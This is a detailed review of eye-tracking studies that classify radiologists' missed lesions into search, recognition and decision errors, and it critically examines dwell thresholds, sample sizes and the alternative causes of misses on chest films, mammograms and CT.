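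An exact dwell-time threshold may not be necessary for many purposes. If two groups read the same images on the same equipment, the differences between lesions affect both groups, so a comparison between them is more trustworthy than either group's percentages of recognition and decision errors. Even then, a difference in reading speed could look like a difference in the kind of errors the groups make. Manning and colleagues found in 2006 that less experienced readers tended to look longer at the nodules they missed.

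### What a study needs to state

Published studies often leave out details that affect the classification. Van De Luecht and Reed list a visual angle for only 14 of the 25 studies they reviewed, and those angles range from one to three degrees. The figures may not be comparable, because the one degree listed for Manning and colleagues is the area within which gaze had to stay to count as a fixation, not the region around a lesion. The review's table doesn't include dwell thresholds.

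For its classes to be comparable with those of another study, a study needs to state:

- how close to the lesion gaze had to come, and how large the tracker's error was
- the shortest pause that counted as a fixation
- the dwell threshold, the reason for it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- whether they compared the threshold with total time, the longest visit or the longest fixation
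- whether there were two classes or three, and where misses with only a brief look went
- the number of readers and misses, and the dwell time for each miss, so that others can reclassify them at a different threshold

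## How misses divide between the three classes

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody based their 30–25–45 split on 20 misses. Researchers have since classified several hundred more, mostly on chest X-rays and mammograms. They chose different regions and thresholds, so many of their percentages can't be compared directly. But in every study in the table below, readers had looked at most of the lesions they missed.

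Donovan and Litchfield give the most detailed counts in *Looking for cancer* (2013). They asked 40 people to search 30 chest X-rays containing 28 nodules. Ten were experts (eight consultant radiologists and two radiographers who report on images), ten were third-year radiography students, ten were first-year students and ten had no experience of medical images. Elizabeth Krupinski's 1996 study of mammograms was much smaller. According to Krupinski and Borah, three staff mammographers and three residents looked for masses and microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium).

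| Study | Images | Readers | Misses | Region | Threshold | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 study | Chest films | 4 | 20 | 3-degree field | 480 or 600 ms | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Krupinski, experts | Mammograms | 3 | 8 | – | – | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Krupinski, residents | Mammograms | 3 | about 21 | – | – | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Manning and colleagues, 2004 | Chest X-rays | 4 | about 36 | – | 1,000 ms | 0% | 35% | 65% |
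| Donovan and Litchfield, experts | Chest X-rays | 10 | 77 | Box 1.5 times the nodule's diameter | 1,000 ms | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| Same, third-years | Chest X-rays | 10 | 78 | Same | 1,000 ms | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| Same, first-years | Chest X-rays | 10 | 102 | Same | 1,000 ms | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Same, untrained | Chest X-rays | 10 | 157 | Same | 1,000 ms | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| Wolfe and colleagues, all misses | Mammograms | 17 | about 400 | 1.5 degrees, or the box around the mass | 480 ms | 34% | 27% | 39% |
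| Same, misses without a false alarm | Mammograms | 17 | about 160 | Same | 480 ms | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The counts marked "about" are estimates from published detection rates. For example, Krupinski's residents found 72% of the lesions, so if they read the same cases as the experts, they missed about 21 of 75.

### Which figures can be compared

The recognition and decision columns are comparable only between rows with the same threshold. The search column depends instead on the region and on how long people searched.

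Donovan and Litchfield found a smaller share of search errors than the 1978 study, even though they drew small regions, which should have increased that share. One likely reason is that their participants spent about 30 seconds on each image, long enough for around a hundred fixations. Manning and colleagues, who found no search errors, allowed up to 40 minutes for 40 images. The readers studied by Wolfe and colleagues made the most search errors, and the example scan paths published from that study have only 10 to 20 fixations each. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But the longer someone looks around an image, the more likely their gaze is to land on any given part of it, whether or not they notice what is there.

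The most reliable result is the share of missed lesions that readers had looked at, which ranges from 66% to 100% across the studies when all misses are counted. The 1978 data were too few to show that readers had looked at most of the lesions they missed, but the later data are much stronger. Donovan and Litchfield's experts had looked at 64 of the 77 nodules they missed, or 83%, with a 95% interval of 73% to 90% that is again probably too narrow.

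Studies of films with more than one abnormality have found similar results. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites work by Samuel and colleagues in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Wu and Wolfe describe a study by Berbaum and colleagues in which 35% of these misses were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors, which leaves 7% for search errors.

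Wu and Wolfe consider the split between the three classes in later results similar to that of 1978, whereas Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, writes that the three kinds of error are traditionally thought to be about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. A 45% share for decision errors isn't very close to a third, but most of the samples are too small to rule out either description.

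*Searching for bone fractures* (Hu, Kundel and colleagues, 1994), which Wolfe cites, tracked the eyes of orthopaedic radiologists, residents and medical students as they examined X-rays of hands and wrists. They looked longer at fractures they missed than at normal bone they correctly passed over. Krupinski's *Influence of experience on scanning strategies in mammography* reports the same difference for breast lesions, and Manning and colleagues found it for lung nodules. Both this comparison and the percentages suggest that readers gave many missed lesions more than a passing glance, but the comparison is stronger evidence because it needs no dwell threshold.

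### Two studies of mammograms

Krupinski's experts and the readers in the bottom row of the table have identical splits of 25%, 25% and 50%. The match is less impressive than it looks, although Wolfe and colleagues call their result a convincing replication. Krupinski's three experts missed only eight lesions between them, through two search errors, two recognition errors and four decision errors. Moving one miss to another class would change two of the shares by 12.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the experts' share of decision errors runs from 22% to 78%.

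The groups of readers also differed. Wolfe and colleagues tested residents as well as specialists, so Krupinski's residents are relevant too. Combining the residents' estimated misses with the experts' gives 28% search errors, 38% recognition errors and 34% decision errors, which is a much looser match.

The 25–25–50 split also leaves out misses in which the reader clicked on a harmless spot. The published averages imply that these were roughly 60% of all misses in the later study, where the first click ended a trial. Of these misses, 40% were search errors and 31% were decision errors.

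Ending the trial at the first click inflates the number of search errors. Suppose Reader H would have looked at the mass on the twelfth fixation, but on the seventh clicks on a dense, harmless patch. The next case appears, and the miss counts as a search error because Reader H never looked at the mass. If the trial had continued, Reader H might have found the mass, glanced at it without recognising it, or studied it and rejected it, and none of these is a search error.

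Wolfe and colleagues were therefore right to report the misses without a false alarm separately. The 25% figure is probably a better estimate than 34% of how often a completed search fails to reach the mass, but it may also be biased. Readers who often clicked on harmless spots when a mass was present also tended to do so on normal images. Leaving out misses with a false alarm could therefore give more weight to cautious readers, who are more likely to look at a mass for a long time and decide against reporting it. If so, the 50% figure for decision errors is too high.

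### The study in which readers looked at every missed nodule

Manning and colleagues asked seven experienced radiologists to mark the nodules in 120 chest X-rays, which contained 81 in total, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Four of the seven also had their eyes tracked on 45 of the images, which contained 33 nodules.

The four radiologists looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. In 65% of the misses (nearly 70% according to a figure caption), their gaze stayed on the nodule for more than a second, so the researchers attributed those misses to interpretation rather than detection. By contrast, the radiologists made 80% of their correct negative decisions within a second. They spent more than a second on nearly 80% of the spots they reported, whether or not they were right.

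The average dwell time makes the 65% figure more convincing. If 35% of the misses involved no more than a second of gaze, the other 65% must have averaged more than four seconds for the overall mean to reach 3.1 seconds. So many of them would probably count as decision errors even at a two-second threshold.

The finding of no search errors is less certain because it rests on few misses. Four readers each searched for 33 nodules, so they had 132 chances to miss one. If they missed 27%, the rate for all seven radiologists on the full set, they missed only about 36. With no search errors among 36 misses, the true share of search errors could still be nearly 10%.

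Manning and colleagues also calculated how conspicuous each nodule was from its size, its contrast, the sharpness of its edge and the variation in brightness in and around it. By this measure, the nodules radiologists missed were no less conspicuous on average than those they found. This fits the idea that the radiologists had seen the missed nodules and misjudged them. But the nodules covered a limited range of sizes and contrasts, and the researchers accept that their measure may not capture what makes a nodule hard to find.

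### Experts and novices

In *Categories of observer error from eye tracking and AFROC data*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) compared eight radiologists, eight radiographers and eight novices searching 120 chest X-rays for nodules. They tested the radiographers before and after six months of training in reading such images. Wrong decisions were the main cause of misses, and search errors were a minority in every group. This gives little support to the idea that novices miss lesions because they don't know where to look, while experts miss them because of difficult judgements.

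The groups had similar miss rates: 41% for the radiologists, 45% for the novices, and 47% for the radiographers before training and 42% after it. But miss rates don't show how many false alarms each group raised to achieve them. In Krupinski's study, experts and residents differed much more in their false-positive fractions (0.13 and 0.53) than in the share of lesions they found.

Donovan and Litchfield found a clearer difference in accuracy. Their experts reported 73% of the nodules and the untrained participants 44%. But the experts looked at 92% of the nodules and the untrained participants at 87%, which was not a significant difference. Most of the experts' advantage must therefore have come from how they judged the nodules they looked at.

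The experts made fewer errors than the untrained group in every class, and the difference in number was largest for decision errors (27 compared with 72). The percentages in the table partly hide this because each group's shares add up to 100%, however many nodules it missed. Search errors, for example, made up 17% of the experts' misses and 22% of the untrained group's, but the experts made 13 of them and the untrained group made 34.

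Among people with some training, the pattern is harder to interpret. Nearly half of the experts' misses were recognition errors, compared with 29% for the third-year students, who missed almost the same number of nodules. Williams and Drew connect the experts' larger share of recognition errors with their shorter dwell times, which averaged 3.1 seconds per nodule, compared with 4.3 for the third-years. With a one-second threshold, experts could have a larger share of recognition errors simply because they decide faster, not because they are worse at recognising what they see.

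Krupinski found the opposite, with recognition errors making up 25% of the experts' misses and 42% of the residents'. The residents reported things readily, which might help explain this, since someone who calls most suspicious spots abnormal will make few decision errors. But the experts made only two recognition errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance. None of these studies shows that people move from one kind of miss to another as they gain experience.

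### CT and other stacks of slices

Results for CT scans vary more widely. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports that readers in Drew and colleagues' 2013 study of lung CT never fixated on about a third of the nodules they missed. This is close to the 1978 figure for chest films. It also fits the separate rates that Van De Luecht and Reed give, 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers, if drillers made most of the misses.

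Decision errors seem to be less common on lung CT than on chest X-rays. In his 2016 review, Wolfe suggests that this is because CT slices separate structures that overlap in a flat image, where a rib can lie across a nodule or two harmless structures can look like one suspicious shape. This separation makes a spot easier to judge once the reader has noticed it. He also suggests that readers may find it harder to keep track of where they have searched in a stack of slices, which would increase search errors.

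The share of search errors could rise even if readers searched as well as before. Suppose that clearer images had prevented seven of the nine decision errors in the 1978 study and changed nothing else. The readers would have made 13 misses instead of 20, and the same six search errors would have made up 46% of the total instead of 30%. A larger share of search errors on CT therefore does not by itself show that people search CT scans less thoroughly.

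Search errors almost disappear in one kind of CT reading. In a colonography fly-through, the reader watches a video that travels along a computer reconstruction of the inside of the colon, looking for polyps (growths that can become cancerous). In *Method for Tracking Eye Gaze during Interpretation of Endoluminal 3D CT Colonography*, Phillips, Boone and colleagues (2013) showed six inexperienced readers eight clips, each under 30 seconds, and counted 15 recognition errors and one search error. Five of the six readers saw the largest polyp, 25 millimetres across, without recognising it. The study used only these two classes for perceptual errors, so its 15 recognition errors can't be compared with those in the table.

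A larger study, *Tracking eye gaze during interpretation of endoluminal three-dimensional CT colonography*, found that readers' eyes followed the polyp in 760 of 787 observations (97%). The video brings each polyp into view and moves past it, so the reader needs to search much less than with a stack of lung slices.

The split also depends on the type of target. Williams and Drew describe a study of breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that produces a stack of slices through the breast. Readers' misses of microcalcifications divided evenly between search and recognition errors, while most of their misses of masses were recognition errors. Microcalcifications are so small that a reader has to look almost directly at them to detect them. Researchers therefore can't apply a single share of search errors for "3D images" to a new task.

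### How test conditions affect the split

In most of these studies, lesions were far more common than in ordinary practice. Three quarters of the mammograms that Wolfe and colleagues used contained a cancerous mass, whereas about 0.3% to 0.5% of women screened for breast cancer have it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of this difference by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 as a single set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in the single set.

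It isn't clear which class of miss increases when lesions are rare. People tend to stop searching sooner, which could cause more search errors. They may also become less willing to report a doubtful spot, which would cause more decision errors. Van De Luecht and Reed found that readers looked longer when they expected more disease, so shorter looks in the clinic could turn some decision errors into recognition errors.

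Laboratory tasks also simplify the work. Wolfe and colleagues shrank their mammograms to fit a laptop screen and gave readers no earlier images for comparison. The readers raised false alarms on about half of the normal images, whereas US clinics recall roughly 10% of screened women for further tests. Readers who report suspicious spots this often will probably make fewer decision errors than they would at work.

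Collecting enough misses in the clinic would be slow. If four women in a thousand have breast cancer and radiologists miss a quarter of the cancers, researchers would have to track radiologists' gaze during about a thousand readings to record one miss. They would need about 77,000 readings to match even the 77 misses by Donovan and Litchfield's experts.

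## Why a lesion that was looked at goes unreported

In nearly every study, radiologists had looked at most of the lesions they missed. This could happen in at least four ways. The radiologist may have been paying attention to something else. The lesion may have blended into the normal anatomy, so that the radiologist saw only ribs and blood vessels. The radiologist may have noticed the lesion and judged it harmless. The radiologist's visual system may also have responded to the lesion without the radiologist becoming aware of it.

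The names "recognition error" and "decision error" imply that dwell time can distinguish between some of these causes. That depends on psychology's eye-mind assumption, which is that people are processing whatever they are looking at.

### Attention on something else

People can move their attention without moving their eyes. In an example from Wolfe and colleagues, someone who stares at a page of text while wiggling a finger at arm's length can attend to the finger, but an eye tracker would record them as looking at the text. Attention probably stays close to the point of fixation in most searches. Even so, people looking for one thing often fail to notice another, however visible it is. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the missed object was unexpected.

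The best-known example in radiology comes from the 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues compared drillers and scanners. They inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into five slices of the last CT scan. Of the 24 radiologists searching for nodules, 20 (83%) did not report the gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a critical review of such experiments by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), reports that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it.

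The radiologists may have missed the gorilla despite its size because it looked nothing like a nodule. Wolfe points out that they were looking for something small, round and white, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. Similarly, in laboratory experiments, people who are tracking black shapes and ignoring white ones notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they track the white shapes. The gorilla study shows that someone can look straight at a large object without noticing it, but it is limited evidence about ordinary misses, because a missed nodule is what the reader was looking for.

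In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists, half of them residents, to mark the lung nodules in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan also showed two abnormalities that radiologists are supposed to report, swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across that was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. When then asked about each finding, 33 radiologists (66%) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said they had seen no sign of swollen nodes. Neither years of experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

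Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan online and ticked the abnormalities they saw on a list. Only one (3%) missed the breast mass, and three (10%) missed the swollen nodes. None ticked either finding for a normal scan, so they weren't simply ticking everything. The mass was clearly easy to see for someone who had it in mind. But the list changed two things, since the radiologists no longer had to hunt for nodules and they saw the breast mass named as a possibility. Radiologists told only to report anything abnormal might have missed the mass more than 3% of the time.

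The gaze data are less clear than those for the gorilla. Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for an average of 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it, but the difference did not meet the researchers' standard for adequate evidence. Times also varied so much among those who missed it that a few must have looked for several seconds and most for much less than the average. The mass was outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look. So the 33 misses probably include some search errors as well as cases where the radiologist looked at the mass but didn't notice it.

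Hults and colleagues question whether this was inattentional blindness. Radiologists know that chest scans sometimes show other diseases, so they may have been giving some attention to that possibility. Noticing the lymph nodes could also have prompted them to look for something else. Whether the radiologists gave the mass no attention or too little matters for psychological theory, but it makes little difference to what a gaze record means.

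A study of MRI scans, which Hults and colleagues also describe, suggests that the task matters outside such experiments. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. But telling readers where to concentrate doesn't always help. In another experiment, researchers told radiologists that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ.

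Hults and colleagues call fixation alone "a poor proxy for noticing". In one study they reviewed, 40 nursing students monitored a simulated patient going into shock from loss of blood and fluid, and the researchers used gaze on the vital signs as their measure of noticing. Of these students, 26 failed to deal with the problem even though they had looked at the relevant signs for at least 200 milliseconds. Some of them may have noticed the readings without understanding them, which a gaze record would not show either.

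### Lesions that blend into normal anatomy

Inattention can't explain every miss. In the 1993 experiment with faint simulated tumours, residents knew exactly where to look and had nothing else to do, yet they scored only a little better than guessing. They were presumably paying attention to the right spot and still couldn't tell the tumour from the tissue around it.

If lesions often go unreported because they blend in, different readers should miss the same ones. Wolfe and colleagues cite two mammogram studies that support this. In one, experienced readers' attention went more quickly to cancers that clinic radiologists had originally found than to cancers those radiologists had missed. In the other, differences between cases explained more of the disagreement among readers than differences between readers did. The metastases in the liver scans used by Mondal and colleagues also varied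 in how often readers missed them. Readers in the two eye-tracking studies never missed 16 of the 91, while specialists in a third study missed a few of the others more than half the time.

*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports that people searching for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L had looked at only about half of the second targets they missed after finding a first. The figure for chest films was about 90%. The review suggests that this is because abnormalities, once looked at, are harder to distinguish from normal anatomy than a T is from an L. Radiologists also know where abnormalities tend to occur, which would make them more likely to look there.

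A nodule with plenty of contrast can still look just like a blood vessel seen end-on. The nodules missed in Manning and colleagues' 2004 study could therefore have been hard to tell from normal anatomy, even though they were on average no less conspicuous than the others.

### Lesions noticed and judged harmless

Readers in the Mayo Clinic studies of liver CT marked only the spots they suspected were metastases. A reader could therefore see a metastasis clearly, decide it was a cyst and leave it unmarked.

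An earlier Mayo Clinic study, which Mondal and colleagues summarise, suggests that readers differ more in this judgement than in what they find. Abdominal specialists detected about the same share of metastases as trainees and other radiologists. But on a measure that also accounts for false alarms and confidence, the specialists scored 0.77, trainees 0.71 and radiologists from other specialities 0.69. The specialists seem to have been better at telling metastases from harmless spots.

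The most direct evidence that readers notice lesions and then reject them is what they say during the search. However, in Berbaum's experiment, readers gave spoken accounts but never mentioned some of the abnormalities they had looked at for a long time.

When a reader does reject a lesion, the decision may have been reasonable. Suppose 20 spots look alike, and 19 are blood vessels and one is a nodule. A reader who rejects all 20 makes one decision error, but reporting them all would cause 19 false alarms. Better training might not help unless it taught the reader to tell the nodule from the vessels.

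### Detection without awareness

The standard interpretation of a brief look is that the reader registered nothing unusual. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* by checking whether radiologists' eyes behave differently at nodules they don't report. Six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical training searched 18 chest CT scans, of which nine were normal and nine contained a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average, or about 57 misses in all.

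The researchers measured dwell time and pupil size at the location of each missed nodule and at the same location in normal scans. They used pupil size as a sign of physiological arousal.

| Group and measure | At missed nodules | Same places in normal scans | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms | 0.005 |
| Radiologists, pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels | 0.04 |
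| Untrained people, dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms | 0.64 |
| Untrained people, pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels | 0.23 |

The radiologists looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, 53 milliseconds (30%) longer than at normal tissue. There is no obvious reason for this difference if they had registered nothing. The average is also well below every dwell threshold in use, so a typical miss in this study would count as a recognition error. This is good evidence against treating a short dwell as proof that the reader's brain did not process the lesion.

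It is much weaker evidence for DiGirolamo and colleagues' conclusion that the processing was unconscious. A radiologist who doesn't report a nodule may still have noticed it. In CDAS's *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules*, a project summary on a US government site for cancer data, DiGirolamo describes recognition errors as falling below "some arbitrary threshold for conscious recognition". But people can consciously dismiss a spot very quickly, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge for cysts, so a short dwell can't establish that someone was unaware of it.

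The averages also don't show how many of the missed nodules the radiologists looked at for longer than normal tissue. If they had looked at one missed nodule in ten for an extra 530 milliseconds and at the rest for only as long as normal tissue, the average would still have risen by 53 milliseconds.

DiGirolamo and colleagues attribute the effect to radiology training because they found no significant difference in the untrained group. That conclusion is too strong with only six people in each group. The untrained people also looked slightly longer at the nodules, and to show that training matters, the researchers would need to compare the two groups' differences directly. The data are also noisy. In the pupil measurements, the untrained group's gap was 288 pixels, about three times the radiologists' gap and in the opposite direction, yet it was not statistically significant.

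An earlier conference abstract, *Non-Conscious Detection of “Missed” Lung Nodules* (DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues, 2023), describes a possible use for these signals. Machine learning software located 78% of missed nodules from gaze and arousal alone, without the CT images or the radiologists' reports. Its practical value depends on how many normal spots it would also pick out. The effect could matter a lot if it is real, so it would be worth running a larger study to try to replicate the dwell-time result and measure the false-alarm rate.

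### Whether training and image quality affect the classes differently

If search errors and decision errors have different causes, it should be possible to change the rate of one without changing the other. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic have tried two ways of doing this with liver metastases.

The first was training. In *A training program to reduce reader search errors for liver metastasis detection* (2023), 31 radiologists took a test, then search training, then classification training, then another test. Both tests used the same 40 CT scans containing 91 metastases. *Targeted training reduces search errors*, the later journal article, adds that the search training included coaching and feedback from an eye tracker. Search errors fell from 10.8% to 8.1%, but neither classification errors, in which the reader misjudges whether a spot is malignant, nor overall diagnostic accuracy improved.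 If the percentages are shares of the 91 metastases, each reader made two or three fewer search errors on average.

This is what one would expect if the two kinds of error had different causes, but memory could also explain it. Every reader received the training, and they retook the same test only two to five weeks after first taking it. Someone who half-remembers where a spot was will look there again, which reduces search errors, but the memory won't help them judge whether the spot is malignant. To separate the effects of training and memory, researchers would need an untrained group that took both tests. Another possibility is that training can eliminate classification errors but takes more than one session.

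The second approach was to change the image. A lower radiation dose makes a CT scan noisier, which should make faint metastases harder to find. Mondal and colleagues combined three earlier studies of the same 40 scans to see which metastases this affected. They used gaze records from 56 readers to classify 75 metastases. They called a metastasis search-error-dominant (search-prone for short) if most of its misses involved less than two seconds of gaze, and the rest were decision-prone. They then looked at how often ten specialists in the third study, who read without eye tracking, missed each type at the routine dose and at a simulated dose 40% lower.

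| Type of metastasis | Missed at routine dose | Missed at lower dose | Relative increase | Odds ratio for detection at the routine dose (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-prone (37) | 82 of 370 (22.2%) | 117 of 370 (31.6%) | 43% | 1.62 (1.19–2.21) |
| Decision-prone (38) | 29 of 380 (7.6%) | 38 of 380 (10.0%) | 31% | 1.34 (0.80–2.24) |

The increase was statistically significant for search-prone metastases but not for decision-prone ones. Mondal and colleagues suggest that noise makes metastases harder to locate but matters less once the reader is looking at one. This is plausible, but the data don't show that the two types responded differently. The relative increases were fairly similar, and the specialists missed so few decision-prone metastases at either dose that a real effect would have been hard to detect.

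The proper test is to compare the two odds ratios directly. Their ratio was 0.82 (95% interval 0.45 to 1.50), so the data are compatible with no difference or with a substantial difference in either direction. The one-second gaze threshold reclassified seven search-prone metastases as decision-prone and brought the odds ratios closer together, to 1.60 and 1.44. The limited evidence for different causes therefore depends partly on the threshold.

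The labels also make the result harder to interpret, because a metastasis could count as search-prone even if readers had looked at it for more than a second each time they missed it. Search-prone metastases may be fainter, which would explain both why readers looked at them for less time and why noise hid more of them. The dose experiment therefore can't separate failing to look at a lesion from looking at it and failing to recognise it.

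### Misses after a first finding

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. These misses are particularly informative because researchers can keep the missed lesion the same. In a typical experiment, they show readers a chest film with a real abnormality, and the same film with an artificial nodule added elsewhere. If readers find the real abnormality less often when the nodule is present, the abnormality's appearance can't explain the difference.

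Radiologists originally called this "satisfaction of search", because they assumed readers were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking. Stopping early would mainly cause search errors. But in the chest-film study by Samuel and colleagues, recognition errors rose by 20% when there was more than one target. Berbaum and colleagues also found that radiologists spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one.

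*From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes two other explanations. Finding one target may prepare people to look for more of the same kind, so that they overlook a different kind. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second targets when both targets were identical. The first target may also use up attention or memory that people need for the second. In one experiment, people were more likely to miss a second target if they looked at it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after looking at the first. In another, they missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it.

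Early stopping now looks more important than it did when that review appeared in 2021. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each main scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both. Sixty untrained people and a smaller group of radiologists searched the scenes, with an average of 30 seconds for each. Both groups found the hard face less often when the easy one was also present. The effect was largest in people who stopped searching soonest after finding the easy face.

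General carelessness is not a good explanation, because the researchers compared each person's results with and without the easy face. But they didn't make anyone stop early, so people who found the second search more tiring might have both stopped sooner and searched less well. Participants also looked for faces in forests, not lesions, although Hollingworth and colleagues chose this task because finding a camouflaged face is more like reading a medical image than picking out a letter is.

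A chest CT study by Berbaum's group may explain why earlier results conflicted. When the scan contained an added nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so their total time hardly changed.

Early stopping could explain misses even if readers looked at most of the lesions they missed. Suppose Reader J glances at a faint nodule for 250 milliseconds, finds an obvious one elsewhere and ends the search. Without the obvious nodule, Reader J might have kept searching, returned to the faint one and recognised it. The miss counts as a recognition error because Reader J looked at the nodule, but the cause was stopping the search too soon.

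### One dwell time, several explanations

The same problem arises with longer looks. If Reader K looks at a nodule for 700 milliseconds and doesn't report it, the gaze record would be the same whether they judged it to be a vessel, were trying to separate it from a rib, or were still thinking about a doubtful spot they had seen a moment earlier.

Each cause can also produce either a short dwell or a long one, so moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Other kinds of evidence can help to separate them:

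| Possible cause | Short dwell | Long dwell | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention elsewhere | The gaze passes over the lesion | The gaze rests there while the reader thinks about something else | The reader finds the lesion when given a different task |
| Blending into anatomy | The spot looks normal at a glance | The reader tries to make it out and fails | Readers miss it even when told where to look |
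| Judged harmless | The reader dismisses it at once | The reader compares it with other spots | The reader describes the spot and gives a reason for rejecting it |
| Detected without awareness | The eyes stay slightly longer than on normal tissue | The eyes keep returning without the reader knowing why | Gaze differs from that on normal tissue, and the reader denies noticing anything |

This evidence is imperfect because asking readers to speak changes how they search, and readers questioned afterwards may have forgotten a spot they briefly considered. A miss can also have several causes, since a faint nodule is easier to overlook when the reader is thinking about something else.

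The class names are therefore best understood as descriptions of gaze. It is only a guess that a reader who made a "decision error" reached any decision about the lesion. The guess may be right more often than not, especially when the reader kept returning to the lesion. But a hospital that wants to know why its radiologists miss nodules will need to ask them what they noticed, or change the task and see which misses disappear.

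## How much a fixation or a long dwell tells

A gaze record can't show why a radiologist missed a particular nodule, but it can change our estimate of the odds that a radiologist found a given nodule. How much the estimate should change depends on how often radiologists look in the same way at nodules they miss.

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often an observation occurs when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose 90% of patients with flu have a cough, compared with 30% of patients without flu. The likelihood ratio for a cough is 90 ÷ 30, or 3. If 10 patients in 100 have flu, the odds of flu are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A cough multiplies these odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 9 of the 10 with flu and 27 of the 90 without it have a cough, and 9 out of 36 is 25%.

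A cough is absent in 10% of patients with flu and 70% of those without, so its absence divides the odds of flu by 7 and brings the probability below 2%. A cough is therefore weaker evidence for flu than its absence is against flu. Gaze evidence is lopsided in the same way.

### Whether the gaze reached the nodule

The most useful counts come from Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*. They inserted 157 artificial nodules, each five millimetres across, at random places in 40 lung CT scans, so they knew what there was to find. Thirteen radiologists searched the scans, spending an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds on each. A nodule counted as covered if a radiologist's gaze came within 50 pixels (about three centimetres) of it.

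The radiologists' gaze had covered the nodule in 990 of their 992 correct detections. But they missed many nodules that their gaze had covered. The radiologist with the lowest success rate reported 47 of 100 covered nodules, and the one with the highest reported 103 of 124.

The low scorer found 47 nodules and missed 110. Gaze had covered 53 of the misses, or 48%. Only two detections among all thirteen radiologists lacked coverage, so this calculation treats every detection as covered. The likelihood ratio is then 100 ÷ 48, so coverage favours detection by about 2.1 to 1. The high scorer missed 54 nodules, and gaze had covered 21 of them, or 39%, which gives a ratio of about 2.6 to 1.

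These ratios are modest. The chance that the low scorer reported a nodule rises from 30% to 47% once we learn that gaze covered it. For the high scorer, it rises from 66% to 83%.

Lack of coverage is much stronger evidence of a miss. Gaze never covered 52% of the low scorer's misses and 61% of the high scorer's, compared with 0.2% of detections across the whole group. So lack of coverage favours a miss by 250 to 1 or more, though the exact figure is uncertain because it depends on just two detections. The ratio is high partly because Rubin's group chose the 50-pixel radius to take in nearly every detection, and partly because someone who notices a nodule in their peripheral vision will probably look at it before reporting it. With a much smaller radius, more detections would fall outside it, and lack of coverage would be weaker evidence of a miss.

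The two radiologists were at the extremes, but averages in a later review, Rubin (2015), *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening*, make it possible to pool all thirteen. Together they had 2,041 chances to find a nodule. On average, 25% of the nodules lay outside the area their gaze covered, and they found 65% of the rest. That implies about 510 nodules never covered, 540 covered but missed, and 990 covered and found. Coverage then favours detection by about 1.9 to 1. (The review also says that gaze never covered 1,050 nodules, but this is almost exactly the total number of misses and doesn't fit the 25% average.)

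If readers look at every nodule they report, the ratio is 1 divided by the share of missed nodules they looked at, so these results are easy to compare with those for chest films.

| Readers | Images | Misses that the gaze had reached | Ratio in favour of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, high scorer | Lung CT | 39% | 2.6 |
| Rubin and colleagues, low scorer | Lung CT | 48% | 2.1 |
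| Rubin and colleagues, all 13 | Lung CT | about 52% | 1.9 |
| 1978 study | Chest films | 70% | 1.4 |
| Donovan and Litchfield, experts | Chest X-rays | 83% | 1.2 |
| Manning and colleagues, 2004 | Chest X-rays | 100% | 1.0 |

A ratio of 1.0 means that the observation is not evidence either way. In Manning's study, the radiologists had looked at every nodule, including those they missed, so knowing that they had looked at a nodule does not help predict whether they reported it. The more completely people look over what is in front of them, the less a record of where they looked shows about what they noticed. Looking is therefore more informative on CT, where radiologists leave much more of the image unexamined.

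The same is true across readers. Rubin's group found a moderate correlation (0.62) between how much of the lung a radiologist covered and how many nodules they found. Squaring the correlation suggests that coverage accounts for about 38% of the variation in nodules found, but this estimate is rough because there were only thirteen radiologists.

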